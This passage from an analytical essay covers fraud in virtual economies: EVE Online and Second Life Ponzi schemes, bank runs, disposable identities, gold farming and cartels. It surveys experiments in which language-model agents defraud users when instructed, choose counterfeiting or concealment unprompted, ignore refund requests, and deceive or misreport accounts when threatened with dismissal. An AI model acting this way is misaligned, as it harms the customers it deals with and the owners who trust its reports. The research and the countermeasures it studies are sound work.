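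The organiser also risks losing everything to a ban or public exposure. If the probability of that in the next few days is *h*, waiting is worthwhile only if (1 − *h*) times the later sum exceeds the present one. Currin Trading grew from 18 to 29 billion ISK in four days, so waiting was worthwhile unless the risk over that period was above 38 percent. Its organiser expected to pass 100 billion by the end of the summer. By this calculation, he planned to stop far too early. He gives sympathy for his victims and the growing paperwork as his reasons.

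### Morbor, Cally and Phaser Inc.

*Currin Trading* also describes an earlier scheme from 2003, when the game was new. A player called Morbor promised to double small sums in a few days and large ones in a few weeks, and took an estimated 10 billion ISK. The scheme collapsed when he fell ill for a few days, and he then tried to sell the money on eBay.

The rival that James 315 exposed was the Eve Intergalactic Bank, which opened in March 2006 and was run by a character named Cally. Its promises looked feasible because it offered only a few percent a month. Depositors earned interest only if they left their money in for 28 days, or three months for deposits of a billion or more, and Cally paid the interest only on request. These rules kept *w* small in the formula.

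James 315 had noticed that all of the bank's employees made the same spelling mistakes. When Cally went on a business trip in June without a computer that could run the game, every teller disappeared too. This was good evidence that one person played the whole staff, though one person could also run an honest bank. Cally confessed to the fraud that summer. Softpedia's *Eve Online Economy Suffers 700 billion ISK Scam* puts the takings at 700 billion ISK plus 100 billion in assets. Guinness World Records' *Largest virtual theft in an MMORPG* lists 790 billion, worth about $29,000, a small fraction of Rempel's dollar figure for the same fraud. According to Husemann's *EVE Online Press conference notes* (2006), CCP could not confirm any total.

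Later organisers took even more. The Escapist's *$45,000 Latest Haul in Eve Online Scheme* reports that the head of an investment venture called Titans 4 U dissolved it and kept 850 billion ISK, or about $45,000. In August 2011, Phaser Inc. closed after eight months of promising returns of at least 5 percent a week. It had advertised a yearly profit of 1,437 percent, but 5 percent compounded weekly for a year comes to only about 1,160 percent. One of its two founders said it had been a Ponzi scheme "right from the start", according to EVE Online's *Ponzi Scheme a Success*, which counts 3,360 active accounts. Guinness World Records' *Most successful Ponzi scheme in EVE Online* puts the number of investors at more than 8,000, which may include people who had already left.

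According to Kotaku Australia, Phaser paid out 345 billion ISK, investors withdrew another 453 billion, and the founders kept 1.034 trillion, or about $51,700. If those sums do not overlap, the founders kept 56 percent of everything that came in.

| Scheme | Promised return | Growth of a reinvested deposit in a year | ISK kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morbor (2003) | Double in days or weeks | 4,096-fold, at one doubling a month | About 10 billion |
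| Currin Trading (2006) | Up to 20% a fortnight | 115-fold | About 30 billion |
| Eve Intergalactic Bank (2006) | About 4% every 28 days | 1.7-fold | 700 to 790 billion |
| Phaser Inc. (2011) | At least 5% a week | 12.6-fold | 1.03 trillion |

Four schemes are too few to establish a rule, and players had more ISK to lose in 2011 than in 2003. But the two 2006 schemes ran at the same time, and the one that promised far less took more than twenty times as much. An investor who avoids only extravagant promises will still be exposed to the more dangerous kind of fraud, which promises less.

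### EBANK

EBANK called itself the largest financial entity ever seen in EVE. By mid-2009 it held deposits of 2.3 trillion ISK, and it split its reserves among several directors so that no one director could take everything. According to The Escapist, its chief executive, Ricdic, had a good enough reputation that he was the one who offered EBANK's help when an insider theft set off a run on another bank, Dynasty Banking.

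In June 2009, Ricdic took between 200 and 250 billion ISK and sold some of it for real money, which he said he needed for a house. CCP banned him for the sale, not for the theft. In Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009), an EBANK director known as LaVista Vista said that the board learned of the theft on 6 June and confirmed it by telephone about twelve hours later. *EBank CEO Removed In Bid To Preserve Public Confidence* (Svarthol, 2009) reports that the board announced on 10 June that it had removed Ricdic for unspecified "misconduct". Customers withdrew about 600 billion ISK over the following weeks, but LaVista Vista called the bank "extremely sound" and said it had massive reserves.

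Less than two months later, a new chairman, Ray McCormack, announced a deficit of 1.2 trillion ISK and froze every account. *EBANK Releases Financial Statements Revealing Depth of Crisis* (Svarthol, 2009) describes a financial statement listing assets of 884 billion ISK and debts of more than 1.9 trillion, a gap of a little over 1 trillion. McCormack also considered 150 billion of the bank's loans toxic, and subtracting those from its assets brings the deficit close to 1.2 trillion.

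Ricdic's theft accounted for about a fifth of the deficit. A default on a loan he had arranged cost more, at 275 billion ISK. Salaries cost 75 billion, and two other defaults cost 72 billion. The board admitted that "auditing was never completed", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *EVE Online player run bank 1.2 trillion ISK in the red* (2009). Dividing the reserves among directors had limited the theft, as LaVista Vista said, but it didn't protect the bank from borrowers who never repaid.

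The run then made things worse for those who stayed. A bank with assets *A* and debts *L* that pays out withdrawals *W* in full is left with a coverage ratio of

(*A* − *W*) / (*L* − *W*)

If *A* is less than *L*, every withdrawal lowers this ratio. A bank that owes 100 and holds 50 can cover half its debts. Once the quickest customers have withdrawn 25, it holds 25 against debts of 75 and can cover only a third. Customers who trusted EBANK's assurances in July in effect paid for the withdrawals of those who did not. McCormack promised to reopen withdrawals when assets reached 90 percent of debts, which he expected to take about a year.

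### Ginko Financial and the ban on banks

Users of Linden Lab's Second Life could sell Linden dollars (L$) for US dollars at about 270 to one. Ginko Financial installed cash machines around the virtual world and took deposits from hundreds of users. In July 2007 it was paying 0.13 percent interest a day, which compounds to about 61 percent a year. One depositor interviewed in MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007) had opened an account with her earnings from hosting a bingo game in Second Life and built it up to $144.

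That summer Linden Lab banned gambling, a business in which Ginko had invested heavily. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and for much of the run Ginko limited each of them to L$5,000 a day, or about $19. Benjamin Duranske, a lawyer who blogged as Virtually Blind (2007), recorded the total deposits shown on Ginko's website. The total rose by L$2.1 million in three hours during the run, to L$194 million. He estimated that customers making 177 withdrawals at the limit would have taken out about L$850,000 in that time. He guessed that Ginko had borrowed around L$3 million and counted the loan as deposits.

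A reader pointed out that the total measured what Ginko owed, so daily interest would raise it even if nobody deposited anything. Duranske then watched the interest arrive one evening, and it was L$250,004, far too little to explain the jump. The loan remained a guess, but the reader's point was also damaging to Ginko, because the bank had been displaying the size of its debts as a sign of strength. It was struggling to pay even though withdrawals so far came to less than 4 percent of that total.

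The explanation emerged at a public meeting on 31 July, which Duranske (2007) describes in *Ginko Wrapup*. Ginko's head, who used the name Nicholas Portocarrero, said he had no liquid funds. He had put money into Second Life shares that he could not sell for what he had paid, and into his own websites. He and his colleagues had also been paying themselves up to a couple of thousand dollars a month each out of deposits. The purpose of the meeting was to announce a rescue plan, in which Ginko would buy a stock exchange called AVIX with money raised by selling shares on AVIX, but the plan collapsed under questioning.

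Ginko then converted every account into bonds paying 3 percent, which holders could sell on another exchange, according to iTnews' *Banking crisis hits Second Life*. The bonds plunged in value and ceased to exist in October. Depositors reportedly lost about $700,000. Duranske never decided whether Ginko was fraudulent or negligent, and Portocarrero's willingness to face his customers is some evidence for negligence. The distinction made little difference to depositors, since hardly any investment could have earned 61 percent year after year.

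After Ginko, residents complained to Linden Lab about other banks that had defaulted, some of which had promised as much as 60 percent a year. In an announcement reproduced in Creative Shed's *Virtual banking* (2008), the company prohibited anyone from offering interest after 22 January 2008 without a government registration or a bank charter. Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks* says the company "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator". The ban set off a run on the remaining banks, as The Week's *A virtual bank crisis* reported. Even an honest bank would have struggled to repay everyone within two weeks if it had lent its deposits out. Some residents also complained that operators were evading the rule by calling deposits "shares" and interest "dividends".

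### Second Life's stock market

The ban did not directly affect stock exchanges, because they offered variable dividends rather than fixed interest. AVIX continued under the name SLCapex. *Unregulated Stock Markets in Second Life* (Bloomfield and Cho, 2011) used its transaction records to measure how investors fared in 32 share offerings from 2007 to 2009, which raised just under $145,000. The sellers were individual residents acting through avatars, with no legal company separating the business from its owner.

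Weighted by the money they had put in, investors lost 71 percent overall. In the 17 cases where the issuer's shares had left the exchange, they lost 94 percent of their capital and recovered the rest through dividends. Only one of those issuers paid out more than it raised, and it had raised only about $155. The shares of the five remaining issuers had risen so steeply that the unweighted average across all 22 issuers shows a gain of 74 percent. Most of that gain was unrealized, and the market had shrunk from about 650 active traders to 100.

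Among the issuers that had left, those that raised more money returned a smaller share of it. Returns were also lower where four large investors held most of the outside shares. Bloomfield and Cho suspected that larger sums were a greater temptation and that some large investors were colluding with issuers. The four largest investors in each offering supplied 56 percent of the capital but bore only 47 percent of the losses. These patterns rest on about 16 issuers. The researchers also had no record of how issuers used the money, so they could not tell fraud from bad luck or bad management. They assumed that shares were worthless once they left the exchange, which may overstate the losses.

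Residents tried to regulate themselves. MIT Technology Review's *Second Chance for Second Life* describes a Second Life Exchange Commission, founded by people who ran exchanges or had listed on them. It set minimum standards for disclosing identities and finances. A Virtual World Business Bureau handled complaints and warned of scams. Neither body could compensate victims. Bloomfield and Cho knew of no firm on SLCapex that had published audited accounts.

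### Which safeguards would have exposed them

An outsider who compared Currin Trading's ledger with its wallet would have exposed the fraud at once. The fund invented accounts to make itself look popular, but they also added billions to its stated debts with no money behind them. A cleverer fraud would hide real debts. To catch that, each depositor must be able to check that the list of debts includes their own deposit.

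At Ginko, a count of liquid funds would have revealed the problem long before the run. EBANK needed a more demanding audit because much of its wealth was in loans. Counting them at face value would have made the bank look healthier than it was, so an auditor would have had to judge which borrowers were likely to repay.

Verifying identities would have ended Cally's bank, since its staff were all one person, and would have revealed that Currin Trading's investors did not exist. It would not have helped at EBANK, where the directors had known Ricdic for years and had his telephone number. At Ginko it would have given depositors someone to sue, but it would not have uncovered the missing money.

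A cap on deposits limits how much each person can lose, but it doesn't expose fraud. With a cap of 100 million ISK, Morty could not have put billions into Currin Trading under one name. But he had many alts, and the head of one corporation used an alt to add 2 billion to his first billion. A cap works only if the bank or the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

### When AI agents take deposits

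A depositor's AI agent could run many of these checks continuously. It could compare a fund's debts with its holdings every hour, trace each interest payment to its source, and notice when the money came from other depositors. EVE players could do some of this by hand, and after the crisis EBANK promised to publish its staff's financial records every week, but few depositors had the patience to check. But an agent can only check the records it can see. It would miss a private loan like the one Duranske suspected, and it might value a doubtful investment no better than a person would.

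Constant checking could also speed up bank runs. If thousands of agents watch the same ratio and withdraw when it falls below the same threshold, a run like EBANK's, which took weeks, could be over in minutes. A sound bank with money out on loan might not survive a run that fast, so banks that serve AI agents will probably need notice periods for large withdrawals.

AI agents also remove the limits that held back Currin Trading. Its creator sent around ten messages a day, drew a poor logo himself, and expected the paperwork to take all summer. Cally gave himself away by writing every employee's posts in the same style. A language model can write thousands of personal appeals, give each employee a distinct voice, and produce years of consistent accounts for a firm that opened yesterday. The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme stays the same, but faster recruitment lets the organiser collect more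 before withdrawals catch up, and may leave less time for anyone to become suspicious.

An AI agent that manages money for an honest owner is more likely to fail the way EBANK did. The agents in Project Vend gave discounts to customers who asked persuasively, and an AI loan officer with the same weakness would lend to persuasive borrowers. The bank would keep paying interest, and its books would look healthy until somebody checked what the loans were worth.

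Prompt payment should therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI-run fund is solvent. Where clients see only the fund's own statements, most of the money lost should be in funds that paid every withdrawal until shortly before they closed. Where an independent party holds the assets and clients' agents can compare them with a complete list of the fund's debts, Ponzi schemes should be rarer and smaller, and most of the remaining losses should come from bad loans and overvalued investments. Records of failed funds would count against these predictions if they showed that missed payments usually gave clients months of warning, or that Ponzi schemes took as large a share of deposits with independent checks as without them.

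## False identities, bots and fraud against trading partners

Currin Trading's ledger listed dozens of investors who did not exist, and one person played the whole staff of the Eve Intergalactic Bank. Both frauds were easy to set up because a new character in EVE costs little or nothing. Most online markets depend on a public record of how each seller has treated past customers, and cheap identities weaken that protection. Someone who owns many identities can use some to vouch for others, abandon any that get a bad reputation, and present one business as many unrelated traders.

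### When discarding an identity pays

A good record is valuable because buyers prefer sellers who have one. Suppose an established seller earns *r* more per week than a newcomer, a newcomer needs *T* weeks to catch up, and a new account costs *k*. A seller who cheats a customer and has to start again under another name loses *k* + *rT*. If cheating brings in *g*, discarding the identity pays when

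*g* > *k* + *rT*

For example, if an established seller earns $10 a week more than a newcomer, newcomers catch up in 12 weeks, and an account costs $15, the record is worth $135. Buyers can reasonably trust that seller with a $50 order, but not with a $500 one. If only a fraction *q* of cheats lose their record, because some victims never complain, the right-hand side falls to *q*(*k* + *rT*).

All of this can take less effort per account when one owner has many. Software can open accounts in bulk, and spare accounts can age while others trade. The creator of Currin Trading waited two months before using his new character, and he could have aged a hundred characters in that time.

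Fake positive votes shorten the wait further. Suppose a marketplace rates each seller by the share of positive votes among the last ten. A seller that also controls buyer accounts can cheat four customers, buy six items from itself, and repeat this indefinitely while keeping a rating of 0.6. Each round costs only the marketplace's fee on the six sham sales.

A marketplace can discourage fraud under new identities by charging for accounts, or buyers can distrust anyone new. But distrust also hurts honest newcomers, who have no stolen money to make up for it.

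### Bots and the sale of game currency

Online games have had automated traders with real money at stake for over twenty years. A bot is a program that plays a character without a person at the keyboard. Some bots mine ore or kill monsters all day to produce game currency, which their owners sell to other players for cash. This is called gold farming. Most games forbid it, so the owners treat bans as a running cost. If a replacement account costs $15 and a bot earns $1 a day, the owner recovers the cost of the account once the bot has run for 15 days without being banned.

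In 2009 CCP banned about 6,200 EVE accounts in an operation it called Unholy Rage. CCP said these were only about 2 percent of active accounts, but the processing load per player fell by roughly 30 percent. Bots never log off, so a few owners can account for a large share of market activity. CCP also competes with gold farmers by selling PLEX tokens, but bot owners can still undercut the price.

In January 2008, Jagex, the British company that runs the fantasy game RuneScape, began blocking trades in which one side gave much more than the other. This targeted gold selling itself instead of individual accounts, because a seller has to hand over coins in the game and receives nothing there in return. The limits also stopped honest players from giving their friends valuable presents, and many players objected. Jagex restored free trade in February 2011 after a player vote, and by that October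 it was carrying out a mass ban of bots.

*Dark Gold* (2010), by Brian Keegan, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad and colleagues, used Sony's logs of EverQuest II to reconstruct trades among known gold farmers, the "affiliates" who traded with them, and all other players. The farmers had a distinctive pattern of trade, but the affiliates masked it by acting as brokers. The paper also compared the farmers' network with a real drug-trafficking ring and attributed their similarities to the same needs for secrecy, resilience and efficiency.

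Even complete logs omitted the most important fact, the dollar payment, because it happened outside the game. An investigator cannot tell from a transfer of gold alone whether an affiliate was an accomplice, a customer or someone who unknowingly sold a sword to an offender. A study that starts from known offenders also has to count undetected offenders as innocent. The operator of a market for AI agents would have the same difficulty identifying accomplices if the agents' owners paid each other through another company's system.

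### One owner behind many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether AI buyers can cope with many false sellers. The simulated used-car market had twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all played by language models, and ran for 50 rounds. In most runs, a single "deceptive principal" controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. It sold only cars in poor condition, worth $5,000 each to a buyer, and described them as better than they were. The asking price for a car in mint condition started at $42,500. Each false seller wrote its advertisements in its own style.

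The fraud was scripted, so the experiment measures how well buyers defend themselves, not how honest the sellers are. Buyers saw up to five random listings per round, with each seller's rating but no name. The principal retired any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 and replaced it with a new one rated 0.8. Because a new identity started with a higher rating, the principal always gained by discarding one with a bad record.

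Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers, and the researchers tested it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. The principal took less than 5 percent of all revenue with three false sellers and between 10 and 17 percent with nine, still far below its 75 percent share of the sellers. The buyers protected themselves largely by not buying, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Some of that drop may have happened because there were too few cars from honest sellers, since only three of those sellers were left.

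Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings while false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each price with the claimed condition and the seller's rating, the principal's share of revenue fell by about 30 percent. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. Training raised the share of false sellers it detected only from 88 to 92 percent, and it accepted only 17 to 33 percent of honest offers.

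The principal had no buyer accounts, so it could not vote for itself. A real owner could create buyer accounts, which would make the ratings that exposed these sellers much less informative.

A large number of sellers can also harm customers even if none of them lies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. Each customer wants particular items and amenities at the lowest price, and a purchase that misses any requirement is worth nothing. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

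Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw, and all of them tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this tendency made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. An owner with a hundred storefronts could exploit both weaknesses by filling the search results and answering first, without making any false statements. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may consider more offers before choosing. Still, the experiment gives marketplaces a reason to limit duplicate sellers even when every listing is accurate.

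### Agents told to commit fraud

*Agent Bazaar* scripted its fraud, and in several other experiments researchers ordered agents to defraud people. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents designed to pursue unlawful goals from unlawful behaviour that emerges without a plan. If agents follow an order to defraud, that shows what a criminal could do with them, but it is weak evidence of what they would do for an honest owner.

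*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the instructed experiments, a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The researchers told the fraudsters that they belonged to a malicious group and should earn as much money as possible from fraudulent posts. Their opening posts came from a set covering 28 types of fraud, including fake investments, prizes, jobs and charities. They could then comment on each other's posts, contact users privately, ask them for money, and plan together in private.

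Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 of the 100 users, compared with 17 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 4 for GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet was more persuasive in private conversation, succeeding in 76.5 percent of its chats against 60.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 found more victims because it posted and commented far more, which kept its posts near the top of users' feeds. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action, but the other models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate among them, at 0.3 percent.

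When Ren and colleagues cut off the private channel between the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters, the number of victims fell from 41 to 17. With the channel open, 41 percent of the victims had heard from at least two fraudsters, compared with 6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a less successful model. One owner can run several agents that pose as strangers and tell the same story, which is more convincing than hearing it from a single stranger.

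Fraud succeeded much more often when conversations could run longer. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8 percent of chats limited to five rounds and 60.2 percent of those limited to forty. Users running on better models were defrauded much less often. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 11 percent of users running on a mid-sized Qwen model, 4 percent of those on a larger Qwen, and 1 percent of those on DeepSeek-V3.

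Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 ordinary users, 15 of 200, and 7 of 500, so adding users did not consistently give them more victims. The limit seems to have been the fraudsters' time, and an owner who can start more agents can remove that limit. When both groups were ten times larger, the fraud spread more slowly at first but eventually reached about the same share of users.

Newer evidence suggests that closed models may have become harder to use this way. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports on simulated romance scams that John Francis, Jonathan Bright and John D. Gallacher ran with 19 models. An agent emailed a request for a bank transfer in 21 of the 190 runs, always with an open model. The count does not show whether the closed models refused or failed at an earlier step, but this hardly matters to a criminal who can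 use an open model instead.

### Agents that chose to cheat

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could advertise a low-quality product as high-quality and make a $6 profit. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller. From a certain round on, sellers could erase their ratings and start again.

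The prompt gave the sellers profit as their sole objective, let them advertise any quality they liked, and included a calculation of the profit from a false claim, but it did not tell them to cheat. On average, 45.8 of the 357 sales in a run were counterfeit, or about 13 percent. A pure profit-maximiser would have cheated on every sale, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and so bad ratings did not reduce a seller's profit.

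Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers during the game, offering two answers to each question. All said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63.4 percent said they would reset their identity to escape bad reviews. These figures are weaker evidence than the sales. In the question about resetting, the researchers told every seller that it had collected many bad reviews through past fraud, whether or not it had, and then described the benefits of a clean record. A seller that answered "yes" had not necessarily cheated or reset its identity.

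*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tests whether models defraud someone when they have the opportunity but no instruction to do so. Its 159 scenarios are based on American court cases. In one, a company has paid for its own product tests, and the model must decide whether to call them "independent". Across 20 models, the fraud rate was 3.0 percent when the model advised a user, 14.7 percent when it drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4 percent when it acted by itself. Rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to over 40 percent.

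The most worrying result for markets of AI agents is that the models chose fraud more often when acting than when advising. An owner who asks a model whether something is legal may therefore get better advice than the model follows when it is in charge. The models hid facts more often than they misstated them, and some committed fraud after noting the legal risk. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a broader test of economic tasks, also found large differences between models. GLM-5 broke the rules in 8.5 percent of cases and the small Qwen2.5-7B in 40.6 percent.

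Buyers can make cheating easier by focusing on price. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents trade services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. When agents met only once and sellers had no liability, the market largely broke down because sellers offered deals that customers were better off declining. When they met repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and customers returned, but sellers got away with widespread fraud because customers looked mostly at the price.

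Sellers may also drop an obligation because nobody enforces it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so dishonesty was not necessary for success.

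### Do losses make agents dishonest?

Some of the agents that cheat may be trying to save a failing business, and AI-run businesses can fail quickly. In a second *Agent Bazaar* experiment, five firms sold one product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each consumer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87 percent went bankrupt. The survivors then charged about 3.4 times the cost. With GPT 5.4, 67 percent of the firms went bankrupt. None did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their prices settled at about twice the cost.

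Instructing firms never to sell below cost helped when consumers compared few prices. When consumers compared all five firms' prices, at least 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had that instruction. This is probably because the cheapest firm then wins every sale while the others still pay overheads, so firms can fail even if none sells below cost.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich presented at the NeurIPS conference, describes three linked experiments. In the first, failures of coordination between agents push simulated businesses into losses. The second examines which tools the agents use to recover the money. The third tests whether agents with a web browser complete illicit purchases when the checkout page hides what they are buying. Bankruptcies were common, and losses could change which tools the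 agents chose, sometimes in favour of harmful ones such as dark-web services. In December 2026 the team repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two whose refusals had been removed.

The experiments show how ordinary business trouble can lead an agent to crime, but the researchers built each stage of that path. An agent can turn to the dark web only if someone has given it the tools, and an agent that completes a disguised purchase may not know what it is buying.

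Other experiments differ on how much pressure matters. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models acted as a company's financial manager. They were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal and that perhaps nobody was watching closely. All four reported the accounts correctly in the two profitable years, but the experiment found malicious behaviour once the losses began. *DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral versions of 1,532 tasks with versions that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The additions increased deception in nine leading models, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

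By contrast, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents whose revenue actually changed as they traded. Agents whose revenue fell over three days had 0.85 times the odds of sending misaligned messages, where 1 would mean no difference. The uncertainty range is 0.28 to 2.45, so the result is consistent with either a large decrease in the odds or a doubling.

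Lei and colleagues also posted alarming messages in the sellers' chat about higher fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in a week. Counterfeit sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, compared with 45.8 in the original market without any pressure. But the original market had no chat between sellers, so the chat, the messages or both could explain the drop. The messages were empty threats, since the marketplace fixed all prices and no loan existed.

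An explicit threat in the instructions therefore seems to make models more deceptive, but nobody has shown that a bad week of sales has the same effect. An owner who wants honest agents should at least avoid telling them they will be shut down if they lose money.

### Which countermeasures worked

| Countermeasure | Study | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels on posts and chats | Ren and colleagues | 15% of users defrauded | 10% |
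| A monitoring model that bans suspects | Ren and colleagues | 15% | 3% |
| All users warn each other | Ren and colleagues | 15% | 2% |
| Buyers told to check listings | Karten and colleagues | False sellers' usual share of revenue | About 30% lower |
| Collateral behind claims of quality | Lei and colleagues | 45.8 counterfeit sales per run | 14.0 |

The fraudsters in the first three rows ran on DeepSeek-V3. Warning labels reduced the number of victims, but the fraudsters' success rate within private chats rose slightly, from 45.8 to 50 percent. The monitor, which judged accounts by their public posts and comments, caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no innocent users. That is a better record than most game companies could achieve. However, a ban does no lasting good if the owner can cheaply open another account, as gold farmers usually can.

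The collateral scheme let a seller stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received something worse could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. A false claim earned $6 if nobody challenged it and lost $2 if somebody did. If the probability of a challenge is *p*, a false claim earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when *p* exceeds one quarter. Counterfeits fell to about 3 percent of sales, and both buyers and sellers were better off. Under the price-war message, collateral reduced counterfeits only from 9.8 to 8.0 per run, though five runs are too few to tell whether that is a real weakness.

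In *FraudBench*, Kolt found that telling models to obey the law reduced fraud and telling them to maximise profit increased it. A marketplace cannot rely on owners to tell their agents to obey the law, because the owners whose agents most need that instruction will leave it out. None of the countermeasures in the table raised the price of a new identity, although a marketplace could set that price more easily than it could improve everyone's agents.

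### Markets where one owner runs thousands of agents

Suppose a marketplace offers free seller accounts, treats new accounts almost as well as old ones, and does not tie them to a verified owner. The condition for discarding an identity predicts that a few owners, each running many accounts, will take most of the money lost to dishonest sellers. Most of these accounts should be new, or old but barely used, and their owners will probably drop them soon after the first complaints. Ratings will do little to prevent this fraud, and mass bans should reduce losses only until the owners replace their accounts.

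A refundable deposit on every account should work better, provided that it exceeds what an account can steal before complaints arrive. An owner with a thousand false sellers has to tie up a thousand deposits, compared with one for an honest firm, and forfeits a deposit each time an account gets caught. The remaining fraud should come mainly from established sellers whose agents leave out inconvenient facts, as the models in *FraudBench* tended to do without being told to.

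Testing this prediction on a real market requires knowing who owns which accounts. Public ratings don't show this, but an operator could find out after the fact from payment records or identity checks. The prediction fails if most losses come from owners with a single long-lived account, or if losses stay the same after the operator introduces a large enough deposit.

The market that Lei and colleagues built could test the reasoning more cheaply, with two changes. Buyers would have less money, so that a bad rating reduces sales, and sellers would have to pay to reset an identity. A seller that spent its whole budget on falsely advertised goods could make $54 a round, against $16 for honest high-quality goods, a gain of $38. If buyers shun a seller after one bad round, cheating and resetting should be common when a reset is free and rare when it costs more than $38. GPT-4o passed up most of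 its chances to cheat even when cheating cost nothing, so the test should also include other models, some instructed to maximise profit by any means. If agents cheat and reset as often when a reset costs $60 as when it is free, the condition does not describe how they behave.

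## How players formed and enforced a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who together restrict supply or keep prices high, and who punish members who cheat. Members have to be able to find the cheats, so the disposable identities that help a fraudster are useless to a cartel. EVE Online's best-known cartel, the Organisation of Technetium Exporting Corporations (OTEC, a play on the oil exporters' OPEC), belonged to five alliances that everybody knew and whose mines could not move.

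### The agreement of 2012

Technetium is a mineral that players extract from certain moons. According to EveNews24's *Moments in History* (2018), players need it to build every "Tech 2" ship and module, the advanced versions of ordinary equipment. An alliance anchored a station above a moon and ran a machine that extracted 100 units an hour. At 100,000 ISK a unit, one moon brought in 7.2 billion ISK a month before fuel and defence. Alliances used the money to replace ships their members lost in battle.

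The stations were hard to destroy, but a small fleet could stop one from mining by damaging it until it entered a protective "reinforced" mode. Such raids were common in 2010 and 2011. On 11 April 2012, an alliance called Northern Coalition tried to take two technetium moons from allies of GoonSwarm, whose members had regrouped after the expulsions of 2010. Later that month, diplomats from GoonSwarm's coalition approached the other large powers. EveNews24's *PL threatening to break OTEC* (2014) names the five that signed the cartel agreement: GoonSwarm, Ev0ke, TEST Alliance Please Ignore (TEST), Pandemic Legion and Northern Coalition.

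The signatories agreed to restrict technetium sales to raise the price, and not to attack each other's technetium moons. They also agreed, to some extent, to help defend those moons. On 8 May, GoonSwarm, Northern Coalition and Pandemic Legion assembled more than 700 pilots to protect a Pandemic Legion moon from an outside alliance. Pandemic Legion repelled the attackers by itself, but outsiders now knew that if they attacked one member, others might help defend it.

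EveNews24 puts the signatories' share of the supply at 90 percent. In a blog post, *Cartel on Neodymium and Technetium* (2013), a player matched a database of moons against a map of territory and found that GoonSwarm's coalition and its allies held 81.1 percent of technetium moons. That count came ten months later and covered a different group of alliances, so it is only a rough check on the 90 percent figure and doesn't contradict it. The post also examined a rival scheme for another moon mineral, neodymium, run by a coalition that included TEST. TEST directly controlled only 22.7 percent of neodymium moons, which were spread over 36 regions of the game. Technetium moons were in 23 regions but mainly in the north.

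GoonSwarm also tried to increase demand for technetium by destroying things that contained it. Hulkageddon was an existing contest in which players won prizes for destroying Hulks, an expensive type of mining ship. In 2012 GoonSwarm offered to fund it indefinitely, and over two months players destroyed about 2 trillion ISK worth of ships. On the weekend of 27 April, in the Burn Jita event, GoonSwarm attacked ships around the game's main trading hub and destroyed another 540 billion ISK worth.

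EveNews24 says these attacks pushed prices up considerably. Players' estimates of the number of technetium moons ranged from about 300 to 400, which would produce 22 to 29 million units a month, worth 2.2 to 2.9 trillion ISK at 100,000 ISK each. Hulkageddon destroyed about 1 trillion ISK a month, and technetium made up only part of a ship's cost. So even if every victim bought a replacement, the extra demand for technetium would have been well below half of normal output. It could still have raised the price if buyers were willing to pay almost anything.

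### When members gain by keeping the agreement

Every member of a cartel is tempted to sell more than its share while the others hold back. Let *C* be a member's monthly profit while everyone cooperates, *D* its profit in the month it cheats, and *N* its monthly profit after the others find out and stop cooperating. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit next month. *δ* is lower if the member is impatient or if the arrangement might end even if no one cheats.

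A member that always cooperates earns a total worth *C*/(1 − *δ*). One that cheats earns *D* once and *N* in every later month, for a total of *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

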